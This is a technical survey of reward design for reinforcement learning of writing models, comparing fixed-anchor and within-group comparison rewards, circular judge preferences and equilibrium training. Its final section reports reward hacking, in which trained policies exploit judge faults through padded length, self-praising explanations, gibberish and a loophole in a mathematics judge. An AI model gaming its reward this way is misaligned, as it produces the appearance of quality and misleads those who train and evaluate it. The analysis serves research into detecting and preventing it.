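Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes text y for a given prompt, and let a be the fixed anchor. With a win-or-loss reward, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) · P(y beats a)

where the sum runs over all the texts that the policy could write. J is the policy's expected win rate against a.

In a round robin, the opponents are samples from the current policy, πₜ. The expected reward of a text is therefore its win rate against that policy:

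wₜ(y) = Σ πₜ(y′) · P(y beats y′)

Training tends to make y more likely if wₜ(y) is above ½ and less likely if it is below. This changes the policy, which changes the win rates at the next step. BRPO, with its random opponent, has roughly the same target.

### When every text has one strength

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger text is more likely to beat any given opponent, so it also has a higher average win rate against the policy's texts. Both rewards therefore rank all texts by strength.

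The rewards differ in how much weight they give to each difference in strength. The table shows the expected rewards of three stories with strengths 2, 1 and 0. The last column gives the reward gap between the two better stories as a share of the gap between the best and the worst.

| Opponent | Strength 2 | Strength 1 | Strength 0 | Part of gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak anchor (strength −2) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 29% |
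| Strong anchor (strength 3) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 68% |
| Policy that writes each story equally often | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |

Training mostly teaches the policy to avoid the worst story when the anchor is weak, and to prefer the best one when the anchor is strong.

This difference can change the outcome when the policy can't write the best text every time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* with a weak, a decent and an excellent text, whose strengths are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose that a bold style produces the excellent text a third of the time and the weak one otherwise, while a safe style always produces the decent text. If the anchor is the weak text, the safe style wins 67% of the time and the bold style 63%. If the anchor is the excellent text, the bold style wins 23% of the time and the safe style 18%. The choice of anchor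 therefore determines which style training favours, even though the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

In the same example, the bold style has a higher average strength than the safe style (0.73 versus 0.69), but the safe style wins 50.5% of their direct comparisons.

### A circle of three stories

Now suppose that the Bradley-Terry model fails, and that story A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7.

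A careful judge can have circular preferences. Suppose the judge compares stories two at a time and prefers the one that is better on at least two of three criteria. It ranks the stories, from best to worst, A, B, C on plot; B, C, A on style; and C, A, B on character. Then A beats B on plot and character, B beats C on plot and style, and C beats A on style and character.

If C is the fixed anchor, B beats it 70% of the time, A beats it 30% of the time, and another copy of C wins 50% of the time. Training therefore moves the policy towards always writing B, even though A would beat B 70% of the time. With A as the anchor, the policy would learn to write C, and with B as the anchor, A. Training settles on one story in each case, and the choice of anchor alone determines which one.

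In a group with one copy of each story, every story has a 70% chance against one opponent and a 30% chance against the other. All three expected win rates are 0.5, so on average the policy doesn't change. When the policy writes the stories unequally often, their win rates differ:

| Current policy | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Fastest to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 30% B, 20% C | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 | C |
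| 30% A, 20% B, 50% C | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | B |
| 20% A, 50% B, 30% C | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 | A |

In the first row, C is the rarest story but grows fastest because it beats A, the most common one. Once C is common, B grows fastest, and then A.

The exact path depends on the update rule. Suppose each step multiplies a story's probability by exp(η · wₜ), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With very small steps, the product of the three probabilities stays at 0.03. The policy keeps returning to its starting point, and each story's share moves between about 18% and 52%. With larger steps, the swings grow.

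Each policy in the table beats the one in the row above it 51.4% of the time, and the first beats the last at the same rate. Training can therefore produce a policy that beats its predecessor at every step and still return to the policy it started from.

### How often are judges circular?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges' preferences are circular in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used two OpenAI models to judge 20 models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. Each judge read each pair of answers twice in each order, and they averaged the four results to express its preference as a probability.

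Xu and colleagues then chose sets of three models and counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent with any ranking:

| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gap, then clear gap | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Clear gap, then similar | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Similar, then clear gap | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three similar | 8.45% | 20.87% |

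A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison among three models would produce a circle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to this rate regardless of which models it compared. GPT-4-Turbo produced circles much less often, but its rate doubled when all three models were similar. Each row uses only one set of models, but the pattern also held when Xu and colleagues checked every possible set of three from the 20 models.

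Samples from one policy are usually similar, so the last row is the most relevant to within-group comparison. A group of 8 samples contains 56 sets of three, so if 8.45% of them were circular, each group would have almost five circular sets. This estimate is rough because both judges are old and AlpacaEval covers tasks such as looking up information and coding, where answers are much shorter than a story or research report.

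Position bias explains part of the circularity. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts for more than 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, circular preferences were more common where the order mattered, but some occurred even where every verdict was the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria can be circular when answers are of similar quality.

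Averaging over both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's circular preferences by 17 to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo often favoured the same position in both orders, so its averages were close to 0.5 and small errors could decide the winner.

Changing the judge's prompt helped little. Adding a checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of circular preferences. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but produced more circular preferences, and allowing ties increased both. The training judge in Writing-RL explained its verdict and could declare a tie, so neither practice is unusual.

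### Rankings that change with the baseline

Xu and colleagues also averaged the preferences over all instructions to get one win rate for each pair of models. The averages weren't circular, but they still didn't fit a single scale of strength. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should then have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

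Such deviations were enough to change rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline and ranked all the models by their win rate against it. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% had the same position in any two. Model A can beat model B directly and still have a lower win rate than B against model C.

Their remedy was to compare all the models in a round robin and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This averages circular preferences over many opponents, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single baseline. They then compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers. With a correction for answer length, the Spearman rank correlation rose from 95.0% with AlpacaEval's fixed baseline to 96.4% with the round robin. The Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models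 have the same order in both rankings, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%.

A full round robin takes many comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also designed a tournament that ranks each new model by comparing it with opponents near its estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the tournament takes 5 comparisons per new model instead of 19, and its rankings were almost as good. A developer who keeps a single baseline can at least choose a mid-ranked model, which worked best for Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

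These experiments rank finished models and do not train any. A leaderboard averages over many instructions before ranking models, whereas training computes rewards separately for each instruction. The rates of circular preferences on single instructions are therefore more relevant to training than the absence of circles in the averages. However, circular preferences caused by random errors will tend to cancel out over many training steps. A judge would pull the policy in circles only if it made the same circular choices each time it compared similar texts.

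### Training against a fixed distribution of opponents

The fixed-anchor objective is a special case of one that Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid the usual assumption that one score per text can replace preferences between pairs. For a single prompt, the objective, which *MallowsPO* (2024) also writes out, is to maximise

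E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here y is sampled from the policy being trained, and y′ from any distribution the developer chooses. If that distribution always returns the same text, y′ is a fixed anchor. Ψ is a non-decreasing function, so a higher chance of winning never gives a lower value. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

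If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the expected win rate minus the penalty. The best policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats y′) / β)

where P is averaged over the opponents if there are several. The reward therefore tilts the reference policy towards texts that beat the anchor. Suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often and C is the anchor. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes B 87% of the time. With β = 1, it writes B only 40% of the time.

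*Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares how different training objectives tilt the policy. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred texts multiplies each text's original probability only by its average win rate. In this example the factors would be 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, so the model would write B 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a small β can move the policy much further towards the winner.

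Ψ can also be the log odds, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds equal s(y) − s(a). Changing the anchor then adds the same constant to every reward, so the best policy no longer depends on the anchor. As *MallowsPO* notes, this Ψ makes the objective the same as that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs.

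However, log odds have no upper limit, so raising the chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.99 adds more reward than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Azar and colleagues found that DPO and training with a reward model can fit the preference data too closely despite the KL penalty, while the version that uses unchanged probabilities was more robust. The usual rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss correspond to this version, because their average is the probability of winning.

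### Training towards an equilibrium

In the circular example, a policy that has learned to beat C loses to a policy that always writes A. Munos and colleagues therefore replace the fixed opponent with the strongest possible one:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

This formula selects the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′. A policy that always writes B wins only 30% of the time against its toughest opponent. A policy that writes A, B and C equally often wins half its comparisons against any mixture of the three stories, so it is the solution.

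This solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing policies can do better by changing alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents it as a way to handle preference cycles.

Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium also represents a divided readership better. In their example, one group of readers prefers text 2 to text 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of readers, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores text 1 slightly above the others, so a policy that maximises this score always writes text 1. The equilibrium policy writes text 1 35% of the time, text 2 35% and text 3 30%. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, the reward-maximising policy would switch to text 2, while the equilibrium would shift only a little.

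Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed objective. When a policy trains against its current self, it can oscillate around the equilibrium, as in the table of three stories. To prevent this, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which uses an opponent that lies between the current policy πₜ and a reference policy μ:

π_mix(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−c) · μ(y)^c

If c is 0, the policy plays against itself, and if c is 1, it plays against the fixed reference policy. With a value in between, the opponent changes as the policy trains but stays partly tied to the reference.

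They prove that, with suitable step sizes, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a KL penalty. After T steps, the KL divergence between the two is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the penalty. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of every text separately. This isn't true of a language model, because each change to its parameters affects the probabilities of many texts.

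In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, Munos and colleagues trained policies against themselves, against the fixed starting model, and against mixtures of the two. PaLM 2 Large judged the results. The policy trained against itself beat the one trained against the fixed model in 78.9% of comparisons. A policy trained against a mixture with c = 0.125 beat the self-trained policy in 59.2% of comparisons and the one trained against the fixed model in 83.7%.

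The different targets don't fully explain this result, because training against the fixed opponent was worse even at its own objective. The policy trained to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time, while the self-play policy beat the same model 98.3% of the time. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all these methods instead of tuning each one, and did not intend the experiment to show which method is superior. The fixed opponent was also a weak model that wrote a new summary each time, unlike an anchor prepared by a stronger model.

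### One policy playing itself

Swamy and colleagues study the same equilibrium, which they call the minimax winner. The usual way to find it is to train two competing policies, but they prove that one is enough. Two copies that start out identical and learn by the same rule remain identical, so a single policy can play both sides. That policy's reward for a text is the win rate wₜ(y).

Their guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training. In the circular example with small steps, each story's average share over a full cycle is one third, which is the equilibrium, but the policy at any particular step may be far from it.

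Allowing for circular preferences has little downside when there are none. If one option beats all the others by a clear margin, the error of the average policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. In general, the error is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, which is slower.

Swamy and colleagues tested the method in simulations. They combined the preferences of three populations over three options so that the overall preference was circular. Training with win rates brought the policy very close to the exact equilibrium, while training with a reward model usually produced a policy that chose one option almost every time.

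A second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge compared where the robot finished. Each direction from the centre lost to the directions just ahead of it around the circle, and within a direction, finishing further out was better. During training, the robot's final position moved round the centre in full circles. The average over training matched the expected equilibrium, but each version of the policy tended to finish in a different place.

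A developer usually releases one version of a writing model, not the average of hundreds. If the policy is cycling, the model's style will depend partly on when training stops. The practical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation data. They left language models to later work.

### Win rates that always have the same sum

In a round robin where ties count half, the group's average reward is always ½. Gao and colleagues show that no change to the policy can therefore raise the group's expected total reward, so the gradient of this total is zero, but GRPO still computes nonzero advantages and changes the policy.

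This is because each extra comparison a sample wins is one that an opponent loses. The gradient of the total counts both effects equally, so they cancel. GRPO instead gives the effect on the other samples a weight of −1/(K − 1), where K is the group size, so their losses add to the sample's credit. The overall weight on its win rate is therefore 1 + 1/(K − 1) = K/(K − 1).

This extra weight does no harm when the reward consists only of win rates. The group mean is always ½, so subtracting it is the same as subtracting a constant, which leaves the average update unchanged. The weight matters when a developer adds another reward that depends only on the sample, such as a score for factual accuracy. With groups of 8, GRPO gives the win rate 14% more weight relative to that score than the developer chose, and with groups of 2 it gives twice the chosen weight.

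Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, a correction for rewards meant to improve the group as a whole, such as bonuses for variety. It credits each sample with the change it makes to the group's average reward. If the reward consisted only of win rates, this correction would remove the training signal, because the average win rate is ½ with or without any particular sample.

They also prove that GRPO's update with such rewards need not be the gradient of any objective. In ordinary training, each sufficiently small step raises some score. No such score can exist in the circular example, because the policy returns to where it started after a full cycle, and the same policy would need a higher score than before.

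An exception is when a text's chance of beating another is ½ plus its own score minus the other's. The update then raises the policy's average score. The Bradley-Terry model comes close to this case when texts have similar strengths. Within-group comparison of similar samples can therefore behave much like training on a fixed objective, if preferences aren't circular.

The constant sum does not prevent improvement either, because the opponents improve with the policy. Suppose the policy starts by writing the three stories with strengths 2, 1 and 0 equally often, and training changes this to 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The new policy beats the old one in 60% of comparisons, but the average win rate within its own groups is still ½. As long as the Bradley-Terry model holds, stronger texts have higher win rates against every version of the policy, so training keeps moving the policy towards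 them.

A developer can't tell whether a policy is improving or moving in a circle by comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one, as the circular example shows. They would have to compare the current policy with several much older checkpoints, or with a varied set of texts that stays the same throughout training.

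## What happens to each reward as the policy improves?

A fixed anchor stays at one level of quality while the policy's writing changes, so its reward is most informative during only part of a training run. Opponents from the policy's own group improve along with it, so a within-group reward stays informative for longer. However, the average within-group reward does not show whether the writing is getting better.

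### A fixed anchor from start to finish

Suppose the policy begins far below the anchor and ends far above it. With a win-or-loss reward, the number of comparisons needed to distinguish two slightly different samples depends on the policy's win rate p against the anchor. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is

1 / (4p(1 − p))

times the number needed when p is one half.

| Win rate against the anchor | Policy's lead in strength | Comparisons needed, relative to 50% |
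|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.9 | 5.3 |
| 20% | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 25 |

A single anchor can therefore work well while the policy's win rate against it is between about 20% and 80%. Outside this range, training quickly becomes less efficient, partly because more and more groups contain only wins or only losses.

Although the table is symmetric, nearly always winning and nearly always losing affect training differently. A policy that nearly always wins has already learned most of what it can from comparisons with the anchor, so training slows down. A policy that nearly always loses has learned little, and its few wins, to which GRPO gives very large advantages, may be the judge's mistakes.

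### Writing-RL's test of anchor strength

Lei and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four different sets of fixed anchors. The model scored 83.71 on WritingBench before reinforcement learning.

| Anchors | WritingBench score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own texts from before training | 86.80 | +3.09 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
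| The highest-scoring text for each prompt | 82.51 | −1.20 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that anchors can be too weak or too strong. They report that when the anchors were the policy's own early texts, the policy soon won almost every comparison and stopped improving. When the anchors were the best available texts, the policy won so rarely at first that training became inefficient and unstable.

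The scores only weakly support the claim about easy anchors. Using the policy's own texts as anchors led to a score 0.18 points lower than using Qwen-Plus texts, while repeated evaluations of the Qwen-Plus model had a standard deviation of 0.23. Even if training against the easy anchors did stall, it had already produced about 94% of the gain from the Qwen-Plus anchors. A longer run might have shown a larger difference.

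The evidence against very strong anchors is better, because the model ended up below its starting point. Too few wins would explain a lack of progress but not a decline. PPO may explain the decline, because it can give negative advantages to nearly every text, including good ones, until its reward-predicting network learns to predict losses. The decline may also be due to chance, since the reported spreads do not include variation between training runs.

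In this experiment, choosing anchors that were too weak barely reduced performance, while choosing the strongest ones reduced it by more than 4 points. A developer who is unsure of the policy's level would do better to start with a weak anchor.

### Replacing each beaten anchor

Lei and colleagues address this by changing the anchor separately for each prompt. Before training, they sort the prompt's five texts by score. The first anchor is the lowest-scoring text, which is about as good as what the policy can already write. If the policy's sample beats the anchor, the text with the next-higher score becomes the anchor when that prompt comes up again. After a tie or a loss, the anchor stays the same.

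An easy prompt can therefore reach its fourth anchor while a difficult one is still on its first. The method needs no extra samples or judge calls, because the verdict that sets the reward also determines whether the anchor changes.

With this dynamic schedule, the smaller Qwen model averaged 84.49 over the three writing benchmarks. It averaged 83.83 with a static schedule, which divided the training set into two parts with anchors of different quality, and 83.41 with no schedule. The gaps of 0.66 and 1.08 points are larger than the spread of 0.09 to 0.23 between repeated evaluations on WritingBench, but they may not be larger than the variation between training runs.

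One version of the paper reports slightly different averages for the two alternatives (83.87 and 83.15) and also gives the score on each benchmark. The dynamic schedule scored 87.23 on WritingBench, compared with 87.32 for the static schedule, and 73.19 on creative writing, compared with 72.73. Most of the dynamic schedule's advantage came from LongBench-Write, where it scored 93.06 and the static schedule scored 91.56, slightly below the model's starting score.

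The dynamic schedule scored 87.23 on WritingBench, only 0.25 points higher than the run with fixed Qwen-Plus anchors. The two runs used different sets of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a well-chosen fixed anchor can provide most of the benefit.

### Lucky wins and the end of the list

The program switches to a stronger anchor after a single win and never goes back to a weaker one, so the anchors will become stronger even if the policy learns nothing.

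Suppose an unchanging policy wins 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of its comparisons against the first four anchors for every prompt. After three visits to each prompt, only 12.5% of prompts still have their first anchor, and 42% have their third or fourth. The policy's overall win rate falls from 50% on the first visit to 36% on the fourth, although its writing has not changed. Lei and colleagues illustrate their schedule with a chart of prompts moving to stronger anchors, but such a chart would show some movement even if the policy did not improve.

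A policy that moves up to a stronger anchor too early is less likely to win again, which partly limits the errors. But the prompt may then remain too difficult for the rest of training. The anchors may also be in the wrong order, because their order comes from noisy pointwise scores.

With groups of samples, a developer could require a majority of the group to beat the anchor before changing it. If the policy's true win rate is 20%, there is an 83% chance that at least one of 8 samples wins, but only about a 1% chance that five or more do, so this rule would prevent most premature changes. Lei and colleagues did not test it, and their PPO runs had only one sample per prompt at each step.

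When the policy beats the last text in the list, that text remains as a fixed anchor, and the policy can keep improving beyond it. This should rarely have happened in Lei and colleagues' runs, because they made about 12,800 comparisons over 3,000 prompts, or four or five per prompt. The policy would have had to win the first four to face the fifth text.

This also makes the ablation harder to interpret. The dynamic schedule rarely used the strongest anchors, which did a lot of harm when used as a fixed set. If the run without a schedule used them more often, part of the dynamic schedule's advantage may come from easier anchors on average rather than from raising the difficulty step by step.

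### Reusing the policy's earlier texts

A developer who runs out of prepared texts could use the policy's own outputs. Jia and colleagues considered using the best text, or one of the better ones, from an earlier group as the reference for the next round of training. They rejected this because the policy improves so much during training that the old text soon becomes easy to beat.

They call the approach problematic but report no scores for it. How quickly an anchor text becomes too weak depends on how good it is. If the quality of 16 samples is normally distributed, the best is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the policy's typical sample would have to improve by that much to match it. Such an anchor might therefore be too strong at first, though noise in the judge's choice of the best text would make it weaker than this estimate suggests.

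*Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) uses a similar anchor for agents that work with tools, though not for writing. Its method, AnchorLoop, alternates between training one model that sets tasks and another that solves them. At the start of each iteration, it freezes a copy of the solver from the end of the previous iteration to use as the anchor, so the anchor is never more than one iteration behind. The current solver produces new answers at every step, while the program stores one group of the frozen solver's answers for each task and reuses it.

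A frozen copy would also provide a short-term measure of a writing model's progress. A win rate against the copy that rises from 50% to 65% within an iteration would show improvement. But if preferences are circular, a series of such improvements does not guarantee long-term progress.

### Why opponents within the group keep pace

Throughout training, the average chance of winning in a round robin or against a random opponent stays at one half, the most informative value in the first table. The developer therefore does not have to predict how good the policy will become.

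However, training can make the policy more consistent, which shrinks the differences between samples. If the typical difference in strength between two samples halves, the judge needs about four times as many comparisons to separate them equally well. Both rewards have this problem. A fixed anchor also has the problem of a win rate that approaches 100%, which within-group comparison avoids.

### What the training curve shows

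If the anchor and the judge are fixed, developers can track progress by plotting the average reward at each step. With a round robin, the curve is flat even as the policy improves.

The same happens when each sample is compared with only one other. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* randomly splits each group into separate pairs, labels the winner 1 and the loser −1, and leaves tied pairs out of training. The average label is therefore always zero. The method then adjusts rewards for length, giving the shortest winner the highest reward, so any change in the average reward would reflect length rather than quality.

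Yang and colleagues state that the reward curve in Tournament-GRPO is not a reliable sign of convergence, because the comparisons change with the samples drawn, their grouping, and each policy update. They use the curve only to check that the reward computation works normally, and measure progress on a benchmark outside the training data.

Their curve can even be misleading, because it isn't flat. With 8 samples and four tournaments between pairs, the group always earns 28 points in total, or 3.5 per sample. If the judge ranks the samples consistently, the best earns 12 points and the worst none, and the average reward after rescaling is 3.5/12, or 0.29. If the samples are so similar that the judge decides almost at random, the totals might run from 1 to 7, and the average reward is (3.5 − 1)/(7 − 1), or 0.42. A rising curve could therefore mean that the samples have become harder to tell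 apart. The extra point for correct formatting also raises the curve as the policy learns the format.

### Early results can mislead

Because the reward is a weak indicator of progress, Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of their 7-billion-parameter model on Du and colleagues' benchmark of research reports. The table shows the scores after the first pass through the training data (step 600) and the second (step 1,100).

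| Tournaments per group | Sets of two, step 600 | Sets of two, step 1,100 | Sets of four, step 600 | Sets of four, step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

At step 600, the best of the ten settings was three tournaments between pairs, but by step 1,100 it was the second worst. The worst at step 600, eight tournaments with sets of four, became the best. Across all ten settings, the rank correlation between the two steps is about −0.27, so the early results did not predict the later ones.

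Yang and colleagues attribute the change to the spread in sample quality. Early in training, some samples break the format or miss important information, and a knockout between two samples quickly removes them. Later, the samples differ in finer points, such as how they use evidence. Comparing four samples at a time and keeping two may then work better because it eliminates competitive samples less harshly.

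This is plausible, but the results do not follow a clear pattern. Between pairs, two tournaments scored 52.96 at step 1,100, three scored 47.81 and four scored 55.04, and there is no obvious reason why three should do so much worse than two or four. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for many of these differences.

Two further experiments with sets of four gave conflicting results. When Yang and colleagues trained with a Qwen3 judge, the setting with four tournaments per group had the lowest score of four settings at step 600 (45.47) but the highest at step 1,100 (55.75). With a 3-billion-parameter policy and the original judge, the same setting fell from first place to third.

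The best number of tournaments per group also depends on the judge. When a judge not used in training scored the models from step 600, four tournaments per group did best. With the training judge, three tournaments had scored best for sets of two, and two tournaments for sets of four.

The instability extends beyond tournaments. Between the two steps, the round-robin baseline improved from 46.25 to 50.57. One pointwise baseline rose from 40.61 to 50.71, while another fell from 38.60 to 32.14. Whatever the reward, a developer who tunes the settings on a short run risks choosing ones that do badly later.

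### Keeping a stable yardstick

The simplest way to measure progress is to test the policy at intervals on something that training does not change. Lei and colleagues evaluated their models on a validation set every 50 steps. Jia and colleagues trained a separate pointwise reward model on human preferences for 211 test prompts and used it to track the policy during training. Pointwise scores work better for tracking progress than as rewards, because their average over many prompts can show a trend even if they are too coarse to rank 8 similar samples.

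Yang and colleagues trained their policy only on comparisons within its group, but they measured its progress against a fixed anchor. Their benchmark's judge scores each report beside a frozen reference report. A very strong anchor works poorly in training because the policy needs some wins to learn from, but this doesn't matter in a test. The best available texts made poor training opponents in Lei and colleagues' experiment, yet a policy whose win rate against a very strong text climbs from 5% to 40% is clearly improving.

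Testing the policy this way on 200 prompts every 50 steps of a 400-step run takes only 1,600 comparisons, an eighth of the number Lei and colleagues used for rewards. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a single test can miss a small change.

The test must also stay separate from training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) applies a strict form of this rule to self-play on questions with known answers. The correct answers never appear in prompts to the policy or the judge and never influence the reward, and training and auditing use separate questions. Stories have no answer key, but a developer can still reserve prompts, anchors and a second judge for testing.

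Using several anchors makes the reward a better measure of quality. If a sample has a 95% chance of beating any one anchor, a group of 8 samples gives no signal 66% of the time with one anchor but only about 4% of the time with eight, assuming independent verdicts. The anchors that Wang and colleagues used never change, so the average number that the policy's samples beat can be used to track its progress. But these anchors all come from one reference policy and tend to be of similar quality, so the policy will eventually beat nearly all of them if it improves enough.

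A developer could also enter one fixed anchor in each group's round robin. For 8 samples, this raises the number of comparisons from 28 to 36, and the anchor's results would show the policy's progress. If every sample beats the anchor, each gains one extra win. GRPO removes that shared gain by subtracting the group mean, and the comparisons among the samples still provide a signal. Jia and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues entered only the policy's own samples, so their experiments do not show how well adding an anchor would work.

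*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) tests a related combination in a different kind of training. In its method, T-SPIN, a model learns to favour reference answers over its own latest answers. As the model improves, its answers approach the references and the difference fades. T-SPIN therefore also compares the latest answers with answers that the model wrote before training. This second comparison remains informative because the early answers stay fixed and it uses differences between scores, which can keep growing. A judge that only named a winner would soon choose the later answer almost every time, so its choices would show little about further improvement.

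## What can a policy exploit in each reward?

Training makes high-reward texts more likely, including those that win only because of a fault in the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises this way but the writing doesn't improve. Some faults are in the judge itself, and a policy can exploit them whatever text its sample is compared with. Others depend on the comparison text.

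### Faults of the judge

Jia and colleagues describe two common faults in reward models for writing. The models tend to give higher scores to longer texts and to texts that end by explaining how well they meet the user's request. To measure the effect of these faults, the researchers trained two policies from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned with GRPO from a pointwise reward model, and the other, Writing-Zero, learned with BRPO from the pairwise judge. A third model had learned only by imitating example answers.

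| Model | Mean length | Mean length of explanation | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise reward, GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Within-group comparison, BRPO | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Imitation only | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

If the first column includes the explanations, they made up 22% of the pointwise-trained policy's average text and 4% of Writing-Zero's. The pointwise-trained policy also began to write gibberish, and its texts became largely unreadable. It still scored highest of the three on WritingBench, but lowest on the in-house test, which used the separate reward model that tracked progress during training.

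This difference can't be attributed to the choice of opponent, because the two runs also used different types of judge and different training algorithms. To isolate the opponent's effect, a developer would have to keep the pairwise judge and the algorithm the same and change only the text that each sample is compared with.

The gap was also much smaller when both policies started from the model that had learned by imitation. The policy trained with BRPO then scored 3.93 on the in-house test, and the one trained with pointwise scores got 3.69. Human evaluators compared the two on 166 prompts. They preferred the BRPO policy's text 28 times and the other's 18 times, a difference that could easily arise by chance, and rated the rest equal.

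A fault does harm only if the policy comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this in mathematics with a judge that accepted any answer lacking the usual box around the final result. One policy began to exploit the fault at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the fault. Language models already write responses of varying length and sometimes explain their own answers, so a writing policy can find faults related to length and self-explanation early.

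A judge that compares two texts can also fail when the writing becomes incoherent. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the better of two generated comments, and swapped the order of the comments to control for position bias. Neither judge chose reliably when one or both comments no longer resembled natural language. Comparison may therefore give little protection once a policy has started to write gibberish.

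### Learning to beat one author

A policy that trains against a fixed anchor may learn what beats that anchor instead of what readers would prefer. It never sees the anchor, and in Writing-RL it trained on each prompt only four or five times, so it had little chance to learn the weaknesses of any single text. An author's weaknesses are easier to learn because they recur across prompts. If one model wrote all the anchors and ended every story with a moral that the judge dislikes, the policy could win more often by leaving out the moral, without improving its plots or characters.

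The risk changes when the same model writes the anchor and judges the outputs, as Qwen-Plus did in some of the Writing-RL runs. A judge that favours its own style would overrate the anchor, and the policy could win more often by imitating that style. Lei and colleagues limited this problem by using a different judge for their final evaluation. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), GPT-4o was the policy's teacher, one of its opponents and the judge in the evaluation.

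Benchmarks with a fixed baseline give indirect evidence. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that outputs without real content could reach high win rates against fixed baseline answers, a fault of the judge as much as of the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their rankings of 22 models with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the Kendall correlation was 0.58 when Qwen3 32B was the baseline and 0.32 when o3 was. They concluded that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Success against a single baseline was an unreliable sign of general quality, even among models that nobody had trained to beat that baseline.

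A weak anchor also makes the reward less sensitive to faults. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that leads the anchor by 3 in strength wins 95% of the time. If it adds a paragraph of self-praise that lowers its strength by 0.3, it still wins 94% of the time. Against an otherwise equal sample from the same group, a response with that paragraph would win 43% of the time instead of 50%. Within-group comparison therefore penalizes this fault more, as long as some samples in the group lack it.

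However, the within-group reward also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly adds 0.3 for the paragraph, the sample's chance of winning rises from 95% to 96% against the weak anchor and from 50% to 57% within the group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which narrows the difference between the two rewards but doesn't remove it.

### Habits that all samples share

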